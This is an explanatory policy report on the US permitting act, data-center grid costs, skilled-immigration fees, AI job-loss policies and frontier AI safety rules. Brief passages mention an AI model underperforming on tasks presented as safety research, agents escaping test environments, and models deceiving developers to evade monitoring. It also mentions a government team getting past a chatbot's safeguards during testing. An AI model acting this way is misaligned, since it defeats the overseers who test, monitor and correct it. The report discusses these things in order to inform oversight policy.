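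Zoning remains a state and local matter. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), a legal guide to the September draft, says that whether a data center gets built still depends first on community support and then on state and local permits. The new environmental rules may change very little for a data center on private land with enough power nearby. They do more for the power plants and transmission lines that supply data centers, which is why Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, called the act "very much a data center bill" even though most of it concerns other things.

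The act treats a company training the world's most capable AI model the same as one mining bitcoin. The September draft defined data centers to include AI training and inference, cloud computing and cryptocurrency mining, and Coin Insider's *U.S. Law Requires New Transmission Pricing for Crypto Miners* (2026) describes the final law in similar terms. None of the law firms' guides to the act mentions a condition on which models a data center may train or how safe they must be.

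### Votes, opponents and the growth estimate

The Senate passed the act by 62 to 33 on November 19, with 14 Democrats and one independent joining most Republicans, according to WXXI News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns* (2026). The House passed it by 249 to 176 on December 1. Mother Jones (2026) reported that 46 House Democrats voted for it and 165 voted against.

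The act split people who want less pollution. Renewable energy companies supported it because wind and solar farms need new lines to reach cities. The Sierra Club, Earthjustice and most other large environmental groups opposed it because it also speeds up gas plants and pipelines and gives communities fewer chances to object. Jeff Merkley, a Democratic senator from Oregon, warned of "a flood of natural gas for data centers". Native American groups feared losing their say over what companies build on their land. The main AI companies avoided public statements about the act, according to Mother Jones.

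Forecasts of how the act will affect emissions differ because they depend on which power plants companies build. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated that US emissions would fall by 4% by 2050 if the act helps connect clean energy to the grid. Kevin Kircher, an engineering professor at Purdue University, found that emissions would rise slightly. The effect also depends heavily on Trump, who said in November that he would not approve permits for wind turbines even if the bill passed. The act lets developers sue if the government deliberately holds back one type of energy, but not until June 2027 at the earliest. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat who helped write the act, said its protections cover about 200 wind projects waiting for Defense Department clearance, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs law to speed up energy projects*.

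The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that the act could add up to half a percentage point to yearly growth, which is probably too high, at least as a lasting effect. An extra half point every year for a decade would make the economy about 5% larger, which is about $1.5 trillion a year at its present size. But the White House also put the gain at up to $243 billion a year, according to The Post Millennial's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act signed by Trump* (2026). That is about 0.8% of GDP, less than two years' worth of the extra growth. The two figures fit together better if the half point is a temporary boost.

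The council has also been much more optimistic than other forecasters in the past. In June 2025 it estimated that Trump's tax bill and wider economic program would raise growth by a little over one percentage point a year for four years. The Congressional Budget Office and independent analysts generally expected the House version of the tax bill to have little effect on growth (Luhby, 2025, *Trump megabill and economic agenda would spur growth and reduce national debt*). The council's estimate covered more policies, such as deregulation, so the forecasts are not directly comparable.

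A more basic problem is that permits are only one obstacle. Some projects now waiting for permits would have gone ahead later without the act, and a developer with every permit may still wait three years for a transformer. The act could easily be worthwhile and still add much less than half a point.

### Dividing the cost of a grid upgrade

State regulators add up what a utility spends on generating and delivering power, divide the total among groups such as households and factories, and set prices so that each group pays its share. Utilities do not usually bill each customer for the particular wires that serve it. The rules for dividing the total are called cost allocation, and they matter much more when one new customer uses as much power as a city.

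Suppose a utility spends $600 million on lines and substations for a new data center, and regulators spread the cost over 20 years and 2 million households. Each household pays

$600 million ÷ 20 ÷ 2 million = $15 a year.

That excludes financing costs. If the utility pays its lenders and shareholders 7% a year, each household pays about $28. If the company cancels the data center after the utility has finished the upgrade, the households still pay, because the utility has already spent the money.

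A data center can also make power cheaper for its neighbors. If it pays $40 million a year toward existing lines, regulators can take $20 a year off each household's bill, more than the $15 that the upgrade adds before financing. Whether households gain depends on how much new equipment the data center needs, how much it pays, and whether it stays long enough to pay for that equipment.

The permitting act forbids utilities to shift the cost of new equipment onto other customers. Libnanews' *Trump signe la réforme énergétique* explains that the data center must cover any spending the utility would not otherwise have made, including on new power plants, storage, transmission and local wires. The data center's owner must provide money or a financial guarantee before the utility starts work, and it still owes the rest if it leaves early. In the example, the $15 falls to zero, and the households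 are also protected if the company cancels.

FERC also has until March 3, 2027, to revise how utilities charge data centers for interstate transmission. The new prices must cover a share of the cost of the existing grid as well as the extra cost of serving data centers. Utilities must charge less to customers who let the grid operator cut their service when lines are full, but the act does not set the size of the discount.

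The rules for local electricity service exclude data centers that connect before December 3, 2026, although Whitehouse had said that the act would make "current and future data centers" pay for grid upgrades, according to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026). The bill the Senate passed covered data centers that use more than 20 megawatts, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* (2026).

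It can also be hard to tell which costs a data center caused. If a utility planned to replace an old line in five years but builds a bigger one now to serve a data center, the two may disagree about how much of the new line's cost is extra. State laws already differ on this. Florida lists the costs that data centers must pay, while Alabama requires them to cover all the extra costs of serving them, according to MultiState.

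Household bills could rise even if data centers paid the full cost of their own electricity service. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that developers must make sure the surrounding community "does not see an increase in electricity prices", but the act only stops utilities from passing on the cost of serving data centers. If data centers buy gas and transformers faster than suppliers can produce them, every utility will pay more for both, and so will households.

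The cost rules should not discourage many developers. If the losses in the Carnegie model grow in proportion to a data center's size, a one-year delay would cost a one-gigawatt center about $5.5 billion. Paying $600 million for an upgrade would be worthwhile if it brought power two months sooner.

### From pledges to binding rules

States began changing their rules before Congress did. In June 2025, Oregon's legislature passed a bill that puts data centers and other computing sites above 20 megawatts in their own customer group. They have to sign ten-year contracts with a minimum payment and pay for new transmission, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon Legislature passes ‘POWER Act,’ targeting industrial energy users like data centers* (2025). A consumer group had complained that large industrial customers of Portland General Electric, including data centers, paid about 8 cents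 per kilowatt-hour, while households paid close to 20. Delivering power to one huge site takes far fewer local wires than delivering it to thousands of homes, so the difference doesn't prove that households subsidize data centers.

Federal regulators started with data centers built next to power plants. If a data center takes over the output of an existing plant, other customers have to find their power elsewhere, even though the data center may use few of the grid's lines. In December 2025, FERC found that the rules for such arrangements at PJM, the country's largest grid operator, were no longer fair, Patteson and Merino reported in *Daily on Energy*. FERC told PJM to offer four new types of service. Under one, a new customer can't take an existing plant's power off the grid until the necessary transmission upgrades are finished.

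Large data centers will also have to meet new reliability rules. A huge data center that suddenly disconnects can disturb the grid much as a failed power plant can. Nixon Peabody (2026), a law firm, expects enforceable requirements from 2027 and says some computing sites of 20 megawatts or more may have to register directly.

In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a "Ratepayer Protection Pledge" at the White House. They promised to supply or buy new power for their data centers and to pay for all the grid upgrades the centers need, according to Financial Express (2026). They also agreed to pay for this capacity whether or not they use it, according to congress.wiki (2026). In July the White House extended the pledge to 187 utilities, cooperatives and data center developers, along with 23 governors. The pledge was voluntary, and Brookings' *The pledge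 to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* argued that the usual rules would still spread hundreds of billions of dollars in new costs among all customers unless regulators changed those rules.

The House tried to write similar promises into law in September, when it passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 to 3. The bill would require state regulators only to consider making customers above 100 megawatts pay the full cost of their upgrades, and regulators could reject the idea. They would have two years to decide, according to POWER's *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge*. Public Citizen, a consumer group, said the bill had "very limited ability" to protect people from higher rates.

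The Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026) argued that if customers should pay for the upgrades they cause, the same rule should apply to a new steel mill. That is fair in principle, but Pam Marsh, the chief sponsor of Oregon's bill, gave a practical reason to treat data centers separately. She said that a 30-megawatt data center uses as much electricity as the city of Ashland, that companies can build one in under two years, and that utilities receive far more requests for power from data centers.

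The permitting act has since made much of the House bill unnecessary. It forbids utilities to pass on the costs that the House bill would only have asked states to consider, and it covers smaller data centers. It also lets states give data centers worse terms than other large customers. But according to an unsigned draft letter to House leaders, *House Oppose Exemptions to Data Center Ratepayer Protections* (2026), the Senate has passed a separate bill, S. 5854, that would exempt some data centers from this protection. Such an exemption would bring back the problem the act was meant to solve, though an unsigned draft is thin evidence.

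### Have data centers raised electricity bills?

Electricity prices have risen while companies have been building data centers. WXXI News reported that the price of a kilowatt-hour rose more than 6% in the year before the Senate vote and 39% in five years. Representative Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat who helped write the Ratepayer Protection Act, said bills had risen more than 18% in a year and a half (Castor (2026), in *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks July 21 2026*).

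Data centers are unlikely to explain most of the national rise in electricity prices. They used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023. The 39% rise over five years averages about 6.8% a year, and prices rose no faster than that in the latest year, even though data centers were growing quickly. But general inflation was higher early in that period, so electricity has recently been rising faster relative to other prices. In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service found "little evidence" that data center demand was affecting electricity rates nationwide, according to East Idaho News.

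National averages can hide large local effects, because data centers cluster in a few places and utilities recover the cost of upgrades from their own customers. In the example above, the 2 million households would pay $15 more a year, but the average for the whole country would barely change. An Oregon consumer group blamed data centers for some of the rise in local bills, but didn't say how much of it.

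The national evidence is also limited to the past. Utilities recover the cost of a new line over decades, so most of the spending on AI data centers is not yet in customers' bills. The Electric Power Research Institute estimates that data centers will use between 9% and 17% of US electricity by 2030, up from about 4.5%. At that size they could raise prices across the country, even though they had little effect when they were small.

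## Skilled immigration, training and job loss

The growth agenda also includes increasing the supply of skilled workers. A company with chips and electricity still needs researchers to design models and electricians to wire the building, and the rest of its investment is less useful if it can't hire them. Governments can train more citizens or admit skilled foreigners. Immigration is usually faster because the workers are already trained.

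### Visas for AI researchers and engineers

Many foreign AI researchers first come to the United States as students. After graduating in science or engineering, they can usually work for up to three years on their student visas. Many then need an H-1B, a temporary visa that an employer requests for a job requiring a university degree. Congress allows 65,000 new H-1Bs a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, and the visas last three to six years, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Halts Trump Visa Restrictions as Appeals Court Rejects Bid*. Universities and nonprofit research organizations can hire outside the annual limits.

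The O-1 visa, for people of "extraordinary ability", has no yearly limit, but applicants have to document awards, publications or similar achievements, which favors established researchers. A green card, which grants permanent residence, lets its holder change employers freely. Because green cards are limited by country of birth, people born in India or China can wait many years for one.

The government used to pick H-1B applications at random when there were too many. A December 2025 rule gives applications for jobs at higher wage levels better odds. A job's wage level depends on how its pay compares with that of other jobs in the same occupation and area, so a senior worker in a modestly paid occupation can have better odds than a new AI researcher who earns more.

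### The $100,000 fee

In September 2025, Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the United States. Employers had typically paid $2,000 to $5,000. The administration wanted to stop IT outsourcing companies from using the visa to replace Americans with cheaper workers. It exempted foreign students already in the country, who make up a large share of new H-1B workers.

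Courts have disagreed about whether the president could impose the $100,000 H-1B fee, as National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government's Appeal Proceeds* (2026) explains. In December 2025, a judge in Washington ruled that the president's power over who enters the country gave him the authority to impose it. In June 2026, a Massachusetts judge ruled for 20 states and struck the fee down as an unauthorized tax. An appeals court refused in July to restore it while the government appealed. Trump extended the fee for another year in September, and a California judge blocked it again at the end of the month.

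US Citizenship and Immigration Services has begun approving H-1B petitions without the $100,000 fee, although it left some waiting past its deadline of 15 business days, according to Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump's $100,000 fee*. The agency will collect the fee if higher courts lift the orders blocking it (Business Today's *H 1B $100,000 fee update US approves petitions without payment*). Employers planning next year's hiring therefore can't know whether they will have to pay it for a recruit from abroad.

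In August 2026 the administration also proposed another way to charge a similar fee, of about $103,000 for each candidate (Bramwell, 2026, *Trump Devises New $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee After Court Defeat*). It would apply to almost every new visa under the yearly limits, including those for students already in the country. Universities and nonprofit research organizations would mostly not have to pay it, because the limits don't apply to them.

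*Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee requirement for another year* (Caldwell, 2026) reports that a separate order directs officials to consider an employer's "recent or planned layoffs" of US workers when they review its petitions, including those already filed. If AI leads technology companies to lay off programmers, this order could make it harder for those companies to bring in foreign AI researchers.

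The White House credits the fee and weighted selection with improving the program. Registrations from the largest IT staffing and outsourcing companies fell from 24,946 to 2,055, and the share of registrants with at least a US master's degree rose from 45.1% to 66.1%, according to Hindustan Times' *$100,000 H-1B visa fee extended by another year*. But the fee applies mainly to people abroad, who are less likely to have American degrees, so that share would have risen even if no better candidates had applied.

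Employers paid the fee for only a little over 700 petitions in a year, while requests to process visas abroad fell by nearly 97% between the two application seasons the White House compared. The fee seems to have effectively barred most employers from hiring from abroad. A company could still hire a new Stanford graduate without paying it, but not an equally good candidate living in Zurich or Bangalore.

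### What skilled immigrants add

The United States depends heavily on foreign AI researchers. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among those working at US institutions, 38% had gone to college in China and 37% in the United States. The country of a researcher's first degree is only a rough guide to birthplace, and counting papers misses the many engineers who never publish. The National Foundation for American Policy, which favors more immigration, found that immigrants had founded or cofounded 28 of 43 leading US AI companies, though successful founders are not typical of immigrants in general.

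Immigrants also contribute to invention through the people they work with. Bernstein, Diamond and colleagues (2022) found that immigrants were 16% of US inventors but produced 23% of patents. To measure immigrants' effect on others, the study tracked inventors whose collaborators died early. Losing an immigrant collaborator reduced an inventor's later output much more than losing a native-born one. Including these effects, the study attributed 36% of US innovation to immigrants.

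But more H-1B visas do not necessarily lead to more inventions. Doran, Gelber and Isen compared companies that won H-1B lotteries in the 2000s with companies that lost. An extra visa had at most a modest effect on a company's patents and led it to hire fewer other workers. The two results are compatible if exceptional researchers account for most of the gains while many visas go to fairly ordinary IT jobs. That would be a reason to choose applicants more carefully. A $100,000 fee does this badly because it selects partly for rich employers.

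### The grid workforce

Researcher visas do not relieve the shortage of electricians, power line workers and technicians. An H-1B job requires a university degree, whereas electricians usually learn through a paid apprenticeship of four or five years. In 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the United States would have about 81,000 openings for electricians each year over the following decade, many of them to replace people who retire or change occupations.

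Data center developers can outbid other employers for these workers. In the Carnegie model, a three-month delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt data center $178 million. If hiring 500 electricians would prevent that delay, the owner could pay each of them up to $356,000 extra and still break even. Homebuilders and utilities can't match that, so a rush to build data centers could slow the grid upgrades that later data centers will need.

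*America's AI Action Plan* proposed training electricians and heating and cooling technicians for this work, but no changes to visas for researchers. Training workers takes longer to help than admitting them from abroad, since an apprentice who starts in 2027 would qualify in 2031 or 2032. But training people for these trades is less risky than training more programmers, because a chatbot can't wire a building.

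### Safety researchers and the same visas

Foreign researchers who test models and look for ways to control them use the same visa system as those who make models more capable. Spread over six years, the 2025 visa fee of $100,000 comes to about $17,000 a year, a small part of what a frontier developer pays a leading researcher. For a university hiring someone who has just finished a doctorate, the full fee is more than the first year's salary. If courts restore the fee, it will therefore push foreign researchers toward the richest laboratories and away from independent safety research.

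Visa type can also affect what researchers do once they are hired. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that competition for staff improves safety because recruits can tell the companies they turned down that they preferred Anthropic's safety practices. Anthropic has an interest in believing this, but the mechanism is plausible while good researchers are scarce. The mechanism is weaker for researchers on H-1B visas, who generally have 60 days after leaving a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Green cards would make it easier for safety researchers to quit in protest.

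Some officials also worry that open recruitment makes espionage easier. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer at Google, with stealing AI secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies. Excluding Chinese researchers would deprive American AI of many of its workers, some of whom would take their skills to Chinese laboratories. Limiting what each employee can access is more precise, and it also helps against remote hackers, whom immigration restrictions don't stop. Anthropic has begun to do this by training and running its most sensitive models on highly restricted computers, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

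### Staffing the government's testers

Government evaluators compete with AI companies for the same people but benefit much less from visas. Most US federal jobs are open only to citizens. A 2025 job posting at AISI, the British testing institute, required a security clearance that normally takes at least two years of UK residency (IT Jobs Watch, *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness London, UK*). Admitting more foreign researchers can therefore widen the staffing gap between companies and the officials who check their models, at least for the first few years.

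The US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The administration has renamed the US body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). If an employee costs $250,000 a year including benefits, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing power. AISI has roughly 100 employees, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). At the same cost per employee, its staff would take up $25 million of its budget of around $80 million, leaving most of the money for tests and outside research.

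AISI pays its most senior researchers in that posting £145,000, just over half of which (£76,230) is a special allowance for technical skills. Most US federal salaries are capped a little below $200,000, about the same as AISI's top salary, so top pay explains little of the difference between the two bodies. Frontier companies can pay several times as much, often partly in shares.

AISI still hires some people who could earn more elsewhere. Davies, a computer scientist who leads one of its teams, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. His team got around the safeguards on a new ChatGPT model in about six hours and shared the results with OpenAI, which tried to fix the problem. One recruit is weak evidence, but a government can offer influence over the most capable models and freedom to publish more cheaply than it can offer higher salaries.

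CAISI has been losing those advantages. It hired and fired a director within days in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. It has also stopped publishing its research. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The move could bring evaluators closer to decisions and perhaps win them more money. But it could also make them easier to overrule, particularly since the center's main duties are not written into law, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out.

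More staff would not solve every problem. Sayash Kapoor, a proponent of the "normal technology" view, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act in the real world (La Nación ran a longer version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). A test might check whether an agent booked the right flight but miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Someone still has to invent better tests, and AI companies most want to hire the people who are best able to do that.

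### Moving researchers to safety

What researchers work on can matter more than how many a country admits. Suppose a country has 1,000 frontier researchers, 100 of them working on safety. If it admits 200 more in the same proportions, 20 will work on safety and 180 on capabilities. Moving 100 of the original researchers from capabilities to safety would double the number working on safety and slow capability work.

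Anthropic did something like this in late 2026. It had already moved dozens of technical employees from the teams that train and run its models to alignment (making models behave as people intend), security, monitoring and safeguards. In November it announced that it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. This second group was about as large as AISI's staff, and Anthropic could move them much faster than a government could have recruited them.

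It is harder to judge how much safer this makes Anthropic's models. Some of the effort goes into computer security, which protects Anthropic's business as well as the public, since stolen models could be dangerous. Anthropic delayed training its next model at the same time, so some of the transferred staff may have had less to do on their old teams. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders can't check the delay and that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety. The same objection applies to the staff moves, because Anthropic could return the 100 people it moved in November to their old teams in February.

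AI agents make it even harder to track how work is divided between capability and safety research. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents working interactively worked six hours for every hour employees worked. If most of those agents work on capability, moving 100 people changes a smaller share of the total work than it seems to. A developer also can't assume that agents are equally good at both kinds of research, since GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks presented as safety research.

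### If skilled labor stops being scarce

Talent policy assumes that skilled people will remain scarce, while many forecasts of transformative AI assume that AI will do much of their work, in some cases by around 2030. This scarcity can last for a while even as AI takes on more of the work, and Anthropic may be an example. As its employees used more agents, they produced more code and closed more sales per person, but human attention became the bottleneck. Even nontechnical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Its hiring managers now emphasize judgment and independence more than technical expertise, and junior positions make up a smaller share of its technical hiring.

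This evidence comes from one AI company studying itself, and a growing company can hire a smaller share of junior staff without hiring fewer of them. But it suggests that talent policy should favor people who can start soon and supervise AI well. A visa for an experienced researcher may bring benefits within a year, while a doctorate that starts in 2027 might finish after AI has taken over the work the student was training for. Someone who expects slower AI progress has more reason to fund the doctorate.

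Training manual workers is a reasonable choice under either forecast. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, suggest that a shortage of robots might temporarily help manual workers even as AI replaces desk workers. But demand for electricians could collapse along with construction if data centers prove to be a bad investment, though old power lines would still need replacing.

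### Policies for people who lose work

The risk agenda also needs policies for people whose jobs disappear. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes several, along with better data on which jobs AI is replacing. Each policy addresses a different problem and requires different evidence.

| Policy | How it works | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | Covers part of the pay cut when someone takes a worse-paid job | Laid-off workers find jobs, but at much lower pay |
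| Retention incentives | Lower taxes for employers that avoid layoffs | Layoffs come faster than workers can find new jobs |
| Training grants | Pay people to learn another occupation | Employers elsewhere have jobs they can't fill |
| Income support | Pays people regularly from tax revenue | The economy needs far less human labor, permanently |
| Capital accounts | Give everyone shares or other assets | Income moves permanently from wages to owners |

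Wage insurance has the best evidence behind it. If a worker loses a job that paid $80,000 and takes one at $50,000, a policy that covers half the difference pays $15,000 a year, usually for a limited time. Because it supplements the wage from a new job, it helps only workers who can find one. The United States ran a small version for older workers who lost jobs to foreign trade. Hyman, Kovak and Leive found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in the long run, but Congress let the program lapse in 2022.

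Retention incentives can be expensive because they also reward employers for keeping people they would have kept anyway. Suppose a company with 100 employees plans to lay off five, and a credit of $5,000 per employee persuades it to keep them. The government spends $500,000, or $100,000 for each job saved. These incentives may also slow the reorganization that AI's productivity gains depend on. Amodei thinks governments should accept such costs because AI-driven growth will probably offset them, but the offset will be smaller if the incentives delay that growth.

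The data so far don't justify permanent income support. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years, though most had seen no effect yet. In the United States, a 0.7% reduction would be a little over a million jobs, or about 30,000 a month. US employers lay off or fire well over a million people in an ordinary month, so the difference might be barely visible in national statistics.

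AI may already be reducing employment among young people in some occupations. In August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, with no comparable fall among older workers. Higher interest rates and earlier overhiring in technology might explain some of the fall, but it is consistent with Anthropic's experience with junior technical hiring and with Chen's warning that companies would stop hiring before they laid people off. Wage insurance and retention incentives would do little for people who have never been hired, so this evidence better supports training and help finding a first job.

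### Sharing the income from AI

Income support and capital accounts rest more heavily on forecasts. Growiec and colleagues model total output as

Y = F(K, G(H, AI)),

where K is physical capital, including chips and robots, H is human thinking and AI is the thinking done by machines. Production needs both physical capital and thinking. If AI remains a tool, it also needs people, and workers keep a substantial share of income. If AI can do every essential task alone, it competes with them directly.

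In the simplest version of the second case, an hour of AI thinking replaces an hour of human thinking, and people's share of the pay for thinking is

H / (H + AI).

Suppose pay for thinking, whether done by people or AI, is 60% of national income. If AI does nine times as much thinking as people do, workers get a tenth of that pay, or 6% of national income. If the economy has also grown tenfold, total wages are the same as before, and nearly all of the growth has gone to the owners of capital and AI. Growiec and colleagues expect the share going to chips, robots and other physical capital to rise toward 100% in the long run, because these would grow more slowly than other inputs.

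They conclude that taxes on wages would not be enough and favor either giving everyone capital or funding a basic income from taxes on capital. US output is about $90,000 per person a year. If 40% of it goes to owners of capital, a 20% tax on that income would fund a yearly payment of $7,200 per person. If output doubled and capital's share rose to 90%, the same tax would fund $32,400. These sums assume that owners can't avoid the tax and that the government spends all the revenue on payments.

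It is hard to delay capital accounts until the evidence is clear, because by then the assets may be far more expensive. A government can start small, as the US did with its 2025 tax law, which created investment accounts for children and a $1,000 federal deposit for those born from 2025 to 2028. Larger accounts would still be useful if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, although taxpayers would have less reason to fund them. Income support is easier to delay, provided the government already has a reliable way to pay people. During the pandemic, many US states took weeks or months to pay unemployment benefits.

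Countries without major AI companies will find it harder to support people who lose work to AI. The United States could tax its frontier developers to fund that support, but a country that only buys their services could lose as many jobs and have much less to tax. In Growiec and colleagues' framework, income from foreign-owned capital and AI leaves the country, which has the same effect on domestic inequality as if an autonomous AI had kept the income.

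## Safety rules for the developers of frontier models

Wage insurance and capital accounts prepare people for an economy transformed by AI. The other policies for AI risk are meant to prevent a catastrophe, mainly through rules for the few companies that develop frontier models. The European Union already has such rules. In the United States, federal rules are still only proposals, but two states have passed laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

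In September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and audits (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Two months later, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier development as a whole.

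| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who checks the developer | Can officials stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | European Commission | Yes, in the EU market |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Mostly the developer, which reports to the state | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Starts January 2027 | Mostly the developer, which reports to the state | No |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | An auditor the developer chooses | No |
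| FRONTIER Act | Proposed, under revision | Independent organizations with a government license | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Independent organizations | Yes, because release requires approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Announced | Not clear from the summary | It would ban superintelligence |
| Amodei's principles | A company executive's proposal | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Yes, including during training |

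### Who has to follow the rules

Most of these laws define a frontier model by the compute used to train it, because a developer can calculate this amount before anyone knows what the model can do. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, a tenth as many.

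A compute threshold gets weaker as training methods improve. Suppose a model with some dangerous ability takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and better methods cut that by two-thirds in a year. The next developer could then train an equally dangerous model with 0.67 × 10^26 operations and fall outside the American rules.

Revenue tests protect small companies but can also exempt well-funded developers that earn little. The two state laws reserve their heaviest duties for developers that earn more than $500 million a year. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have exempted every developer earning $50 million or less. Under that draft, a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell could have trained the world's most capable model without any duties. The July bill seems to close this gap, since a cosponsor,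 Representative Scott Franklin, said that it ties coverage to spending on AI research and development (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

### Safety frameworks and risk assessments

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), writing when the state laws were still bills, described these frameworks as explaining how a company assesses and reduces risks and keeps its models secure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus forming around this approach. Frameworks act on the safeguards between a dangerous capability and a catastrophe.

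California mostly lets companies choose their own safeguards. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains why. A legislature may lock in bad rules if it acts early, but may act too late if it waits. On this reasoning, the first law should produce evidence for later ones. It should let the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards, and give officials the means to check them.

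The weakness of this approach is that a company can limit its liability by promising little in its framework. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy of its own. Companies may understandably not want a court to enforce their most ambitious goals, but keeping separate documents makes the published framework a less reliable guide to what they will do. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties, while the EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue.

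A risk assessment applies the framework to a particular model. Under SB 53, developers publish a report when they release a frontier model and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Amodei would require an assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). Internal models matter because a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release was behind the Hugging Face attack.

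An assessment made before training is a forecast, and AISI's forecast for Zero Energy was badly wrong. An assessment also depends on the good faith of whoever writes it. Mowshowitz couldn't see how to specify a risk report that Meta or xAI couldn't easily game.

### Outside testers and embedded evaluators

Outside testers find out what a model can do and try to get past its safeguards, while auditors check whether the company kept the promises in its framework. A company with a weak framework can pass an audit even if its model is dangerous. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam.

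The White House Accord has four layers of control: technical monitoring, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. It does not establish a common auditor or testing method (Business Standard's *US AI accord*). After a meeting on December 3, the White House said the companies would hire their auditors by the end of the month and have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (*US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027*, 2026). The auditors could therefore start work a month before there are common standards to check.

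The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would rely on independent organizations to do the checking. Under the original FRONTIER bill, a new under secretary of commerce would license these organizations, WLRN reported. Licensing helps keep out unqualified evaluators, but evaluators still have a conflict of interest if developers choose and pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating.

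Even an honest evaluator needs someone to act on the results. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, said outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026)).

Embedded evaluators work inside the company and see much more than a finished model. In *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026), Michael Parekh, a former Goldman Sachs analyst, compared them to the examiners that bank supervisors station at banks. They might notice that staff are ignoring a monitor's alerts, or that a model behaves worse in ordinary use than in tests. Since mid-October, six METR researchers have had roughly the same access to new Claude models as Anthropic's employees, according to Punto Informatico's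 *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

Mowshowitz argued that evaluators get less access than the companies promised, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. Evaluators who depend on a company's permission may also hesitate to criticize it. The SAFE AI draft would address both problems by embedding government evaluators in the companies to test models before internal use or release. The government would need many more testers than it has. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that the June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the federal testing center, ten times its current funding.

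### Incident reports and stolen models

Incident reports help prevent further failures. If one company reports that its agents found a way out of a test environment, others can close the same gap. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours. The EU also requires reports of serious incidents.

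The definition of an incident determines how much officials learn. FPF found that the June federal draft, unlike the state laws, did not require actual harm for an event to count, so it would have covered more near misses. But it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, which are among the most useful to know about.

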